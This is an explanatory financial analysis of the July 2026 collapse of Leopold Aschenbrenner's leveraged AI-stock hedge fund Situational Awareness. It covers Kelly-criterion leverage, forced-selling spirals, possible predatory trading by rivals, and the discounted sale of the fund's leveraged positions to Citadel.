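Suppose AI stocks have a volatility of 60%, so their variance is 0.36, and beat cash by 36% a year on average. Even with such an extraordinary edge, f is 0.36 divided by 0.36, or 1, so the best amount to borrow is nothing. The table assumes that cash pays 4%. "Typical" means the median, which half of such funds would beat.

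| Leverage | Long-run growth rate | Typical value of $100 after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5% | $119 |
| 1 | 22% | $125 |
| 2 | 4% | $104 |
| 3 | −50% | $61 |
| 4 | −140% | $25 |

The growth rates are continuously compounded, so one can be below −100% without the fund losing everything. At this volatility, leverage of 4 would be the best choice only if the stocks beat cash by 144% a year. For the fund to keep up with cash, the stocks would have to beat cash by 72% a year.

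The 60% figure for annual volatility may also be too low. It implies a typical monthly move of about 17%, but the six holdings fell by an average of 43% in July. If volatility were 100%, the same 36% edge would justify investing only about a third of the money and leaving the rest in cash.

Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, assumes a 40% edge and 50% volatility, which give a best leverage of 1.6 and typical growth of 17% in half a year. At that leverage, a 439% gain in six months would happen less than once in a century, so Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, argues that investors should have taken the return as a sign of luck and too much borrowing. Applying the same assumptions to leverage of 4 supports his argument. The typical half-year is then a loss of 18%, but a gain of 439% or more happens about once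 every five or six years, making it about 25 times as likely as at the best leverage.

Brown's exact odds are only rough, because his model assumes steady volatility and few extreme moves, and a portfolio with options and a stock that rises tenfold doesn't behave like that. He also goes too far when he writes that betting twice the Kelly amount guarantees losing everything. At exactly twice, long-run growth equals the cash rate, and steady ruin begins with somewhat larger bets.

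Cliff Asness, who runs AQR, told The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly". The article wrongly describes full Kelly as seeking the highest possible return with no regard for risk. The Kelly formula divides by the variance, so it gives a smaller bet for a riskier investment.

Asness's advice is still sound, for two reasons. First, even if the edge is exactly as large as the investor thinks, betting the full Kelly amount carries a one-in-two chance that the money will at some point fall to half its starting value, measured against cash. Betting half as much cuts that chance to one in eight and keeps three-quarters of the growth above the return on cash. Second, nobody knows their edge exactly. If it is half what they believe, a bet they think is full Kelly is really twice Kelly, and they earn only the return on cash despite the risk. samirvarma says that professionals bet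 a half or a quarter of the Kelly amount for this reason.

Whether Situational Awareness exceeded full Kelly depends on its leverage, which is disputed. samirvarma thinks the fund far exceeded it. At leverage of 4, the fund would have been past double Kelly by both Brown's numbers and those in the table. At leverage nearer 1.5, it would have been at about full Kelly by Brown's numbers, before counting the options and shorts.

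### The case for borrowing heavily

The Kelly formula's result depends on the edge assumed, and someone who believes the forecast would consider 36% a year too low. If AI companies are about to earn several times what the market expects, their suppliers' shares could rise several-fold in a year. On this view, the time to borrow is before other investors reach the same conclusion and bid the shares up. For much of 2026 this looked right. Even after the crash, as samirvarma recounts, one commentator argued that if Aschenbrenner is right and keeps taking risks, he will probably make tens of billions for his investors.

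But even a very confident believer shouldn't borrow much if the shares might halve. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that they will rise fivefold within a year and a 50% chance that they will halve. Your expected return is 175%, yet the leverage that makes your money grow fastest is slightly below 1. If the chance of the fivefold rise is 90%, the best leverage is about 1.8. It stays below 2 as long as the shares might halve, because at 2 a halving would leave you with nothing to invest.

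Even a temporary halving can wipe out a leveraged fund. The shares can fall 43% in July 2026 even if a forecast about AI revenue in 2027 is entirely right. A fund that owns its shares outright can wait for them to recover, but a fund with leverage of 4 would already have lost all its capital. On a podcast in June 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Aschenbrenner about investors who had been right about a technology but wrong about the timing. Aschenbrenner answered that "not blowing up is task No. 1 and 2".

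A better argument concerns the investors rather than the fund. Kelly's formula applies to all of a person's wealth. Someone with $100m who puts $2m into a fund with leverage of 4 has $8m of exposure to AI stocks, which is a modest bet. They also can't lose more than the $2m, so for them the fund works somewhat like a call option. samirvarma accepts that Jane Street may have thought of its investment this way.

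That is a sensible way to invest, provided the investor knows the fund might go to zero. This reasoning doesn't help anyone who had a large part of their wealth in the fund, and it is weaker for someone who believes the forecast. If AI stocks are going to multiply over several years, the important thing is to still own them at the end. The investor could get the same exposure by putting $8m into a fund that doesn't borrow. A 43% fall would then cost $3.4m instead of $2m, but no bank could force a sale, and the investor would still own the shares if they recovered.

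## How falling prices became forced selling

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chipmakers and their suppliers, doubled in the first half of 2026. It then fell 11.4% in the first two trading days of July, according to Schwab Network's *Chip Stocks Kick Off July on a Sour Note* (2026). By 17 July it was down 18.2%, according to van Doorn's *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July* (2026).

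### The July sell-off

Investors had begun to doubt that spending on data centres would be profitable. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026), in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, blame worries about huge capital spending and higher borrowing costs. The two worries compound each other because companies borrow to build. Suppose a $10bn data centre earns $1bn a year before interest. If the builder borrows the whole cost at 5%, it keeps $500m a year. At 8% it keeps $200m, and a modest shortfall in revenue would turn that into a loss. Hoffman (2026), in *Bets against AI companies spike*, noted on 21 July that the war with Iran also threatened to revive inflation, which tends to push interest rates up.

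In the middle of the month, cheaper open-source models from China raised another doubt about the fund's bets on chips, power plants and data centres, according to The Next Web's *Situational Awareness ran two auctions at once*, which retells the Wall Street Journal's account of the fund's last week. If developers could get the same ability from less computing, they might need fewer of all three.

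The worst days came in South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung make up more than half of the Kospi, the main share index. On 28 July SK Hynix fell 14.7%, Samsung 13.4% and the Kospi 10.8%, according to The Energy Mag's *Aschenbrenner’s $24B AI Hedge Fund Unwinds Trades After Losses*. Hunter, Wee and Lee report in *South Korea $2 trillion stock rout breaks records* that the next day SK Hynix published disappointing results and the Kospi dropped by as much as another 12.6%. SK Hynix lost 35% over the month (Fortune, 2026). Situational Awareness had been an anchor investor in SK Hynix's US listing on 10 July, meaning it committed early to a large purchase, according to the newsletter writer bitfinance in *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader*.

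Six of the fund's main US holdings had fallen by an average of 43% by 29 July. The Next Web reported that the fund had $5.7bn in SanDisk and $5.6bn in Micron at the end of June. By 29 July, SanDisk was down 55% and Micron 36%, so the fund lost about $5bn on the two stocks if it kept both positions until then. That is about a sixth of the roughly $30bn that The Next Web says the fund lost in July, or a quarter of the $20bn loss implied by the New York Times's lower figure for the fund's size.

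News outlets give different figures for how far chip stocks fell in July. Benzinga's *Semiconductor ETF SOXX Eyes Worst Month Since 2001* (2026), published on the morning of 30 July, reports that a large chip-stock fund was down 27% for the month. Vlastelica (2026), in *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*, puts the PHLX index's loss for all of July at 21%, its worst month since October 2008. Much of the gap comes from a rebound in the last two days of the month, which came too late to help Situational Awareness.

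Software stocks rose in July as chip stocks fell. Benzinga's *Chip Stocks' Worst Month Ever Versus Software* (2026) reports that the ratio of a chip fund's price to a software fund's more than quadrupled between April 2025 and June 2026, then fell faster in July than ever before. From 23 to 31 July alone, one software fund rose 10% while a chip fund fell nearly 7%, according to AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026). The Free Press reports that the software companies Aschenbrenner bet against rose more than 30% in two weeks. That looks too high for most of them, since samirvarma calculated rises of 17% to 37% for five large software companies over nearly the whole month.

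A losing short position also grows, which makes it more dangerous than a losing stock. A fund with $100 of equity might hold $120 of AI stocks and $60 of software shorts, for total positions of 1.8 times its equity. If the stocks fall 43% and software rises 25%, it has $68 of stocks, $75 of shorts and $33 of equity. Its positions are now 4.3 times its equity, even though it hasn't traded. To shrink the shorts, it has to buy software shares, which pushes their prices up further.

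### The letter of 24 July and the search for cash

Writing to his investors on Friday 24 July, Aschenbrenner reported the 439% gain for the first half of the year and acknowledged that the sell-off had hurt the portfolio, particularly in Asian technology stocks, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness seeks fresh capital after tech sell-off* (2026). He argued that prices now offered the best chance to buy AI stocks since early 2025 and said Anthropic's expected stock market listing might lift them. He gave existing investors until 1 August to add money.

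Buying more at lower prices made sense for someone who believed the forecast, but money that arrived on 1 August couldn't meet a margin call in July. Over the next few days the fund asked existing investors and its banks for capital, and offered to sell some investors assets from the portfolio. One person told the Financial Times that these approaches were ad hoc and not an organised fundraising.

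By Wednesday 29 July the fund was trying to sell part of its stake in Anthropic, a portion worth $3.5bn according to Roytburg. The Next Web reports that the fund offered a 20% discount and gave buyers 12 hours. Anthropic must approve any transfer of its shares, so the fund could approach only firms that already owned some. A group of buyers was hours from completing the purchase when the fund chose Citadel's offer for its listed stocks instead.

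Everyone the fund approached also learned that it was in trouble. One of the people it called was David Mann, who runs a family office with its own Anthropic stake. "He needed the money and was sounding people out," Mann told the Journal.

### The arithmetic of forced selling

Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, explains that when a fund with large, concentrated positions sells shares to meet a margin call, it lowers the price of the shares it still holds, which are the collateral for the rest of its loans.

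Suppose the fund is already at the highest leverage its lenders allow, L. After a fall of x, each $1 of equity has shrunk to 1 − Lx, and the assets it supported are worth L(1 − x). The lenders now allow assets of only L(1 − Lx), so the fund has to sell the difference:

L(1 − x) − L(1 − Lx) = L(L − 1)x

At leverage of 4, a fund whose stocks fall 10% must sell 4 × 3 × 0.10 = $1.20 of them for every $1 of original equity. That is a third of the $3.60 of stocks it has left. The amount it must sell grows roughly with the square of leverage.

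| Leverage | Sale after a 10% fall, per $100 of original equity | Share of remaining stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $7.50 | 6% |
| 2 | $20 | 11% |
| 3 | $60 | 22% |
| 4 | $120 | 33% |
| 5 | $200 | 44% |

These sales are small if the market can absorb them. But if every $12 of sales pushes the price down another 1%, a fund with $100 of equity and leverage of 4 goes through several rounds of selling.

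| Round | Fall in price | Stocks after the fall | Equity | Stocks it must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $360 | $60 | $120 |
| 2 | 10% | $216 | $36 | $72 |
| 3 | 6% | $135 | $27 | $26 |
| 4 | 2% | $107 | $25 | $7 |

The rounds of selling end with about $24 of equity left. The original 10% fall cost the fund $40, and its own selling cost it another $36. The stock ends up 26% lower, so people who own it without borrowing lose 26%. The example favors the fund by assuming that each batch of shares sells before the price drops.

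The rounds of selling don't always shrink. If the first $120 of sales pushed the price down by more than a sixth, the second sale would have to be larger than the first. A fall of a quarter would leave the fund with nothing.

The same arithmetic explains why the fund was willing to give up a fifth of the value of its Anthropic shares. At leverage of 4, each $1 of cash from outside the leveraged portfolio means the fund can avoid selling $4 of stocks, so $3.5bn of cash would have avoided $14bn of sales.

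How well this describes Situational Awareness depends on its leverage, and the margin calls are a clue to that. If the whole fund had leverage of only 1.5, and the banks required equity of 15%, its stocks would have had to fall 61% before a margin call. But the borrowing may have been concentrated in part of the fund. Zuckerman and colleagues report that Citadel bought only the listed stocks that the fund had financed with borrowed money, and that the fund kept the others. A fund with $100 of equity might own $75 of assets outright and combine the other $25 with $75 of loans to buy $100 of stocks. Its leverage would be 1.75 overall but 4 on the stocks bought with loans. This would help explain why the Journal's figure of three to four times is much higher than the leverage implied by the fund's size and losses.

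### How much the fund's own selling moved prices

The fund owned enough of some small companies that its trades could move their share prices. At the end of March it held 8.2% of Core Scientific and roughly 4–5% of Applied Digital and CleanSpark, according to SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026). SpotGamma, which sells market data, argues that the fund's selling probably amplified the July fall.

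The fund's stake in SanDisk was probably too small to explain the stock's fall. It owned 0.8% of the company at the end of March, and its $5.7bn holding in June was still less than 2%. Yet SanDisk fell further than the other five stocks in samirvarma's calculation. The downward pressure also extended beyond the fund's holdings. SpotGamma found that Cipher Mining, which the fund had never owned, rebounded on 30 July by more than any stock in the portfolio that Citadel had bought.

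Many other investors had borrowed to buy the same kinds of stocks, and the formula applied to them too. Over three trading days in July, hedge funds cut their positions at the fastest pace Goldman Sachs had recorded in three years, according to bitfinance. In South Korea, individual investors had bought heavily into leveraged exchange-traded funds, which promise a multiple of each day's return. A fund that promises double must end each day with leverage of 2, so after its stocks fall 10%, it sells $20 of stock for every $100 of equity it had before the fall, whether or not its manager thinks the price is good. One investor who had borrowed against his apartment to trade complained to Fortune that the government had made things worse by allowing these products.

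### When lenders and markets weaken each other

In *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009), the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Heje Pedersen explained why markets can suddenly become illiquid. Market liquidity is how easily someone can sell an asset without moving its price. Funding liquidity is how easily traders can borrow. Each depends on the other. Traders using borrowed money normally buy when prices drop too far, which keeps the market liquid. If those traders lose money or their lenders pull back, they stop buying and may have to sell. Prices then swing more, which makes the collateral riskier and lenders still more cautious.

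Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguish a loss spiral from a margin spiral. The rounds in the table above are a loss spiral, in which falling prices reduce equity and force sales even though the lenders' terms stay the same. In a margin spiral, the lenders tighten their terms. After its first sale, the fund in the table has $240 of stocks and $60 of equity, or 25% of the value of its stocks. If the bank responds to the turmoil by requiring 40%, the fund can hold only $150 of stocks and has to sell another $90, even if the price doesn't fall further.

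The margin spiral depends on what lenders know. To a bank, a fire sale looks much like bad news about the company. The bank sees the price become more volatile and protects itself by asking for more collateral, which makes the fire sale worse. If it could tell that the stock had fallen only because somebody was desperate to sell, it would expect a recovery and could safely lend more against the stock.

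The known facts about July fit the loss spiral best. In the letter that Sen and Saini saw, Aschenbrenner told investors that keeping within the fund's risk limits became harder as "market liquidity dried up". Roytburg describes him selling stock to meet the banks' demands and pushing prices down further. There is less evidence for a margin spiral. bitfinance reports that the banks went from weekly to daily reviews of the fund, but a bank can check its collateral more often without raising the percentage it requires.

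### Whether rivals traded against the fund

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Predatory Trading* (2005) showed that traders who know somebody has to sell can profit by selling too, just when the seller most needs them to buy, and then buying back later.

Suppose a fund must sell ten shares of a stock priced at $100, and each share sold lowers the price by $1. If the fund sells alone, the price falls to $90 and it receives about $950. If a rival sells ten shares first, the rival receives the $950, and the fund then sells as the price falls from $90 to $80, receiving about $850. The rival then buys ten shares back for about $850 as the price rises to $90 again. It has made about $100, the same amount the fund lost by selling second. The price ends at $90 in both cases, but in the second it first falls to $80, where a fund with more shares in its account could face another margin call.

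In the model, traders can also profit by setting off a rival's crisis, and the damage can spread to others who hold the same assets. The strategy works best when the distressed position is large, the market is thin and few traders know about it. If many know, they compete to buy the shares back, which leaves less profit for each.

The Journal reported, according to Roytburg, that rivals worked out what Aschenbrenner owned and shorted it, betting that he would have to sell. The Next Web adds that they could have drawn on the reports prime brokers regularly send clients, which describe what the brokers' hedge fund customers are doing as a group without naming them. In July these reports showed leverage in technology stocks falling, which suggested that a large fund was in trouble. Traders had already studied Aschenbrenner's holdings and could see those stocks dropping.

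Rivals could plausibly have identified the fund, but it is harder to establish how much they then harmed it. In the four days from 24 July, Nebius, Bloom Energy, SanDisk and Core Scientific fell between 9% and 24%, while Adobe and other software companies that the fund had shorted rallied. An attack by rivals could have caused these moves, but so could the fund selling its own stocks and buying back its shorts, or thousands of other investors abandoning the same popular trade.

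The best evidence against a large attack by short sellers comes from S3 Partners, which tracks short selling. Its founder, Bob Sloan, told Bloomberg that the firm's data showed no widespread predatory trading, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness losses driven by crowded AI trades, not short-seller attack*. The number of shares sold short had risen during the year by 122% at T1 Energy and 98% at IREN, but fallen by 10% at SanDisk and 7% at Applied Digital. At CoreWeave it had fallen by about two-thirds from its June peak.

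Many of those shorts were hedges rather than bets on a fall. CoreWeave and Core Scientific have issued convertible bonds, which the holder can exchange for shares. Hedge funds often buy such bonds and short the shares to offset the risk, and Sloan estimated that this hedging accounted for 30–40% of the shorts in the two companies. Many investors were also pessimistic about stocks in general. On 21 July, before the fund's troubles were public, Hoffman reported that bets against companies in the S&P 500 had recently reached $1.4tn, the largest share of those companies' stock since at least 2010.

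But S3's data can't rule out predatory trading. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, a predator can sell shares it already owns, which doesn't show up as short selling. A trader could also use put options, or open and close a short within a few days, and either would barely show up in a comparison over the whole year.

The timing is a stronger reason to doubt that rivals were the main cause. Chip stocks had already lost 18% by 17 July, a week before Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors. Rivals probably made the last few days worse, and because the fund had borrowed money, those days could determine whether it kept its portfolio. But the fund was vulnerable to rivals because it had already lost so much.

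Some traders on social media accused Citadel's sister company, Citadel Securities, of engineering the crash. Citadel Securities had told clients that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, should surprise markets by raising interest rates, and Bloomberg reported on 28 July that the call was making investors more nervous. Two days later Citadel bought the fund's stocks. bitfinance looked into the accusation and rejected it. Citadel Securities had been predicting rate rises since the spring, so a plot against Aschenbrenner isn't needed to explain why it did so again in July. Three of the twelve Federal Reserve officials who voted that week also wanted a rise.

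### The bank-run comparison

After the sale on 30 July, Aschenbrenner wrote to investors again. "We let you down this month," he told them, and he admitted that the fund had come closer to a permanent loss of capital than was acceptable. He also said the trading in stocks that the public associated with the fund was "essentially similar to a bank run: vulnerability begetting more vulnerability."

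The fund was exposed to something like a bank run. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of the money out for years. If enough customers expect the others to withdraw, each has a reason to withdraw first, and a bank that could have repaid everyone eventually runs out of cash. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modeled this in 1983. Similarly, a trader who expected the fund to sell did better by selling first, and every such sale made it more likely that the fund would have to sell. The fund's lenders faced a similar problem, because if one bank seized its collateral and sold it, the others' collateral would lose value.

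The fund's investors, however, were not rushing to withdraw their money. Most had agreed to leave it in for years, according to bitfinance. The banks, at least according to public reports, did not rush to sell before one another either. Faber (2026) reported in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* that the banks were working with the fund to reduce its positions in an orderly way, and were offering a group of its long and short holdings to buyers. By that Wednesday, the fund had met every margin call, according to bitfinance.

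Situational Awareness had lost money before other traders had reason to trade against it, because the stocks it owned had fallen a long way and those it had shorted had risen. Its lenders were enforcing terms it had accepted in advance. A bank run, by contrast, can start from fear alone, so it can destroy even a bank whose loans are good.

A bank can't avoid the risk of a run without giving up much of its business, which is turning deposits that people can withdraw today into loans that last for years. Governments insure deposits and central banks lend in emergencies partly for that reason. A hedge fund can own SanDisk without debt, but Aschenbrenner chose to borrow.

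## How the sale to Citadel was arranged and priced

To raise cash in the last week of July, Aschenbrenner offered the fund's private shares in Anthropic to a few venture investors while negotiating with large trading firms over its listed stocks. The investors bidding for the Anthropic shares did not know about the talks with the trading firms.

### From first contact to signature

Accounts differ on when Citadel got involved. The Wall Street Journal reported that a Citadel executive contacted Sven Khatri of Situational Awareness on Tuesday 28 July, according to 赵's summary on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *“AI股神”崩盘记*. Bloomberg's sources put the approach late on Wednesday 29 July, according to 杨's *抄底Situational Awareness后，Citadel旗舰基金单月急涨6%* on the same site. Both may be right, if an exploratory call on Tuesday led to a serious proposal on Wednesday night. In a third Wallstreetcn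 article, *本轮牛市“最大神话”落幕*, 龙 writes that the whole affair took 36 hours, which, counted back from Thursday morning, puts its start on Tuesday evening. The "under 24 hours" in the Bloomberg and Financial Times accounts would then cover only the negotiation.

On Wednesday the fund began seriously looking for buyers. That night, according to the technology newsletter TBPN, Bloomberg reported that the fund was trying to raise capital, which made public a problem that many rival traders had already guessed. Fortune (2026) reports that Patrick and John Collison, who had backed the fund from the start, spent hours at its offices during the talks. Griffin took part from London.

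Citadel had two competitors for the portfolio, Millennium Management and Jane Street. Millennium, another large multi-strategy hedge fund firm, thought the portfolio was too risky for a high bid. Jane Street wanted a low price as a bidder, but it had also invested in Situational Awareness, so a low price would reduce the value of its own stake.

The talks with Citadel at first covered all of the fund's listed holdings, but the final deal included only those that the fund had financed with borrowed money. Aschenbrenner expected prices to recover and wanted to keep as much as he could. The two sides signed at about 9:10 on Thursday morning, 20 minutes before the US market opened. If the stocks had opened sharply lower before they signed, the fund might have faced another margin call, and Citadel would have had to rethink its bid.

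### The Anthropic shares

Anthropic's rules limited who could buy the fund's stake in the company. In May 2026 Anthropic had warned that any transfer of its stock without its board's approval was "void", according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). A buyer without that approval could have paid billions of dollars for shares that Anthropic didn't recognise. The fund therefore approached firms that already owned Anthropic shares: the venture capital firms Sequoia and Greenoaks, the New York investment firm XN, and DFO Management, which invests the fortune of the computer maker Michael Dell. Bloomberg named the founder of Greenoaks and a foundation belonging to the founder of XN among the fund's investors.

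The buyers had 12 hours to decide. *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026) takes its figure from the Journal's reconstruction. 赵 gives 10% from the same reconstruction. The Citadel sale was also at a 10% discount, so the two discounts may have been mixed up. Anthropic's valuation in May was $965bn, according to The Next Web. A 20% discount on that would value the company at $772bn.

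A group led by Greenoaks worked through the night. Anthropic approved the transfer, and the purchase was due to close at 8 a.m. on Thursday. That morning, Aschenbrenner told the buyers that he had reached a better arrangement with Citadel, which infuriated some of them.

The fund sold none of its Anthropic shares in July, so the word "sold" in Dina's headline is wrong. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness explored private asset sales before striking Citadel portfolio deal*, which draws on Bloomberg, also reports that no sale was completed. The fund had offered $3.5bn of its stake, which was worth about $5bn, and kept all of it. Aschenbrenner backed Anthropic in his November letter to investors, as Dina reports. This suggests the fund still owned shares then, but doesn't show how many.

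The Citadel offer could have been better for two reasons, even though it meant selling far more. First, the fund may have given up less value for each dollar it raised. A seller who accepts 80 cents for an asset worth $1 gives up 25 cents for every dollar of cash received, while a seller who accepts 90 cents gives up 11 cents. This advantage disappears if the Anthropic discount was really 10%. Second, selling Anthropic shares would have left the fund still owning the falling stocks and owing most of the money it had borrowed to buy them.

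### What Citadel bought

Early reports disagreed about how much of the public portfolio Citadel bought. Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* (2026) says the fund sold its "public book", meaning its listed positions. In *The Situational Awareness Collapse*, Baijal, a lecturer in risk management at Columbia, says the fund sold its entire public equities book. 李, in *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*, cites the Financial Times as reporting that the fund sold most of its listed stocks, about $16bn worth, and still held some public positions afterward. Zuckerman and colleagues reported in the Journal on the day of the sale that Citadel bought only the positions the fund had financed with borrowed money.

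The Journal's version is the most convincing. It is the most specific, and Hedgeweek, summarising Reuters, also reports that Citadel took over the part financed by prime brokers and that the fund kept both listed and private investments. The Journal's version also explains how the other could have started. Citadel and the fund did discuss the whole portfolio, so someone who knew only about the early talks would have described a sale of everything. Since the fund had financed most of its listed stocks with loans, "the bulk of the portfolio" and "the part financed with borrowed money" can describe the same sale.

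The fund's next 13F can't settle the matter, because by the end of September the fund had started buying again.

Short positions probably went to Citadel too. The article by 龙 describes a package of longs and shorts, and the banks had offered buyers a mixed group of holdings on the Wednesday. To transfer a short position, the seller hands over the obligation to return the borrowed shares, along with enough cash to buy them. Suppose the fund owes $50 worth of Adobe shares. At market prices, it would pay Citadel $50 to take over that obligation. If Citadel charges an extra 10%, the fund pays $55.

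The published accounts don't state whether "10% below market" applied only to the stocks or also to the shorts. On a package with $100 of stocks and $50 of shorts, a 10% charge would cost the fund $10 if it applied only to the stocks, and $15 if it applied to both.

The fund held much of its exposure through total return swaps, according to 龙, so it did not own the underlying shares and could not sell them itself. There are two usual ways to transfer such a position. Citadel could take the fund's place in the contract, and the bank would keep the shares. Or the bank and the fund could end the swap, and the bank could sell the shares to Citadel. Both require the bank's agreement, so the fund could not sell this portfolio without its lenders' cooperation.

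### Where the money went

Citadel could have paid the fund enough cash to repay its debt, or taken over the debt and paid less cash. The fund would be equally well off either way. For example, suppose a fund sells stocks worth $100 for $90 and owes $80 on them. The buyer can pay $90, of which $80 goes to the banks and $10 to the fund, or take over the $80 loan and pay the fund $10. Reports that Citadel "took over" the leveraged positions are consistent with either method. Aschenbrenner told investors that day that the fund had no leverage left.

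The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much went to the lenders. At a 10% discount, Citadel would have paid $14.4bn for the $16bn of stocks. The fund was left with a portfolio of about $10bn. If that was nearly all investments, as Reuters describes it, the fund kept little of Citadel's money and used nearly all of the $14.4bn to repay debt. On that estimate, just before the sale the fund would have had $26bn of assets, $14.4bn of debt and $11.6bn of equity, so its assets were 2.2 times its equity.

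That is close to what a fund with $45bn of assets and $30bn of equity at the end of June would have reached after July's losses. The estimate could be far off, because it leaves out the shorts, and the debt was smaller if part of the remaining $10bn was cash. But it supports the idea that the fund's borrowing was concentrated. On these numbers, the stocks Citadel bought were worth $16bn and had $14.4bn of loans against them, so the discount used up all the remaining equity in that part of the portfolio.

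### What a 10% discount costs

Selling at a discount reduces a fund's equity in the same way as a fall in price. A fund with leverage L that sells all its assets at a discount of d loses L times d of its equity. If it sells only half of them, it loses half as much.

| Leverage at the time of the sale | Equity lost if the fund sells everything at a 10% discount | Equity lost if it sells half |
|---|---|---|
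| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 15% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 50% |

How much of a fund's equity a discount wipes out depends on its leverage on the day of the sale, which is higher after prices have fallen. A fund with $400 of stocks and $100 of equity has leverage of 4, and would lose $40, or 40% of its equity, by selling everything at a 10% discount. If its stocks first fell 15%, it would have $340 of stocks and $40 of equity, so its leverage would be 8.5. Selling at the same discount would then lose it $34, or 85% of its remaining equity.

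By the rough estimate above, the discount cost Situational Awareness $1.6bn, or about 14% of the equity it had left on Wednesday night. The cost would have been higher if the fund had sold its whole portfolio at 10% off, but it kept its Anthropic stake and other holdings out of the sale. The fund lost 67% of the $30bn of equity it had at the end of June. The discount accounts for about 5 of those 67 percentage points, and the rest had little to do with the price Citadel paid.

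### Why not sell share by share

A large seller pushes the price down. Traders often estimate by how much with a rule of thumb based on the square root of the amount sold:

cost ≈ (typical daily move in the price) × √(shares to sell / shares traded in a day)

If a stock typically moves 6% a day, or just under 100% a year, selling a quarter of a day's trading volume costs about 3%, a full day's volume 6%, and four days' volume 12%. The cost reaches 10% at a little under three days' volume.

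A 10% discount would have been a large one for shares in SanDisk or Micron, which are heavily traded, but possibly a small one for shares in smaller companies such as Core Scientific, where the fund had owned 8% of the shares in March. The fund also held custom-made options, according to the Journal's reconstruction. Those are harder to sell than shares because few traders quote a price for a contract with exactly those terms. By selling everything together, the fund avoided being left with the positions nobody wanted.

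The rule assumes that other traders don't know who is selling or how much more they have to sell. By Wednesday many traders did know, and could sell first or wait for a lower price. That would have made each sale cost the seller more than the rule implies.

Citadel's own sales give some idea of how hard the positions were to sell, though Citadel had no lender forcing it to hurry. It took about three weeks to sell more than 80% of them, and made almost 100 block trades (large, privately negotiated sales) worth over $4bn in total, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel offloads 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio*.

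Selling slowly reduces the effect on the price, but the seller still holds the unsold stocks in the meantime. If a fund sells equal amounts on each of ten days, and the portfolio moves 6% a day, chance alone will typically move its average sale price up or down by about 11%. The fund has roughly a one-in-six chance of getting at least 11% less than the first day's price. An investor without debt might accept that risk, since prices are about as likely to rise. But a fund close to its borrowing limit may not survive a fall long enough to benefit from a later rise.

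If a fund can't meet a margin call, its lenders may seize the collateral and sell it, and they have little reason to hold out for a good price. If a bank has lent $85 against $100 of stocks, it can sell them at a 15% discount and still get all its money back, while the fund loses its entire $15 stake.

The risk of seizure can justify a larger discount than trading costs alone would. If an orderly sale would cost 5% and a seizure 25%, a certain 10% discount is better when the chance of seizure is above one in four. With leverage, the fund should accept the 10% discount even when seizure is somewhat less likely than that, because a 25% discount might wipe it out.

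The Anthropic sale would have reduced this danger but not removed it. Selling $3.5bn of shares at a 20% discount would have raised $2.8bn and, using the same rough figures, cut the debt from $14.4bn to $11.6bn, against $16bn of stocks. If the banks required equity of 15%, the next margin call would have come after the stocks fell by about another 15%. South Korea's main share index had just fallen by more than 10% two days running.

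### Whether the price was fair

Citadel took a risk in buying $16bn of stocks. The purchase equalled more than a fifth of the $71bn it manages, and a further 10% fall would have wiped out its discount. Ghose (2026), in *Citadel pounces*, points out that a buyer had no time to study the companies in detail or arrange loans, so it had to know the stocks already and have the money and risk controls in place before the fund called. Few firms could do that, and keeping that capacity available costs money in the years when nobody needs rescuing. Ghose compares Citadel to JPMorgan, which is often the only bank able to buy a failing rival at short notice. When the hedge fund Amaranth collapsed in 2006 after losing bets on natural gas, it had to pay JPMorgan and Citadel to take over its remaining energy trades.

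Citadel also faced competition from Millennium and Jane Street. Both employ plenty of people who can value a stock portfolio, and neither was willing to outbid Citadel. *Hedgefondjätten köpte rivalens aktier till reapris* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish report on the sale, calls the price a bargain but gives the same account of the bidding. Aschenbrenner also had another offer, the Anthropic sale, which he could have completed an hour before he signed with Citadel, but he judged Citadel's terms to be better.

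The price was arguably too low because shares had already fallen by Wednesday night, as traders expected the fund to dump its holdings. That fear went away once a strong buyer owned the shares, and the stocks rose on Thursday, many of them by more than 10% according to TBPN. If a stock closed at $100 on Wednesday and rose to $110 on Thursday, Citadel's price of $90 was 18% below Thursday's price. It is unclear from the accounts which market price the 10% discount refers to, but it was most likely Wednesday's close, since the parties signed before trading began.

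A bidder could have foreseen some of that rebound, because buying the portfolio would end the forced selling. The stocks were also less risky for Citadel than they had been for the fund. Citadel could reduce its risk at once by shorting a chip-stock fund, and it faced no margin call. A 10% fall in the $16bn portfolio would have cost Situational Awareness about 14% of its equity but Citadel only about 2% of the money it manages. John Pfeffer, an investor in the fund since its launch, told the Journal that "it felt like he was being hunted". The Tuesday call, if it happened, came before the fund's losses were public.

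Both sides could gain from the sale because the stocks were worth more to Citadel than to a fund about to lose control of them. Suppose the fund expected to get $82 for every $100 of stocks if it sold them itself, after allowing for the risk of seizure, and Citadel was willing to pay up to $96. At a price of $90, the fund would gain $8 and Citadel would gain $6. At $83, the fund would still gain $1, but Citadel would gain $13. A seller in a hurry usually gets little more than the lowest price it would accept, unless other buyers bid the price up.

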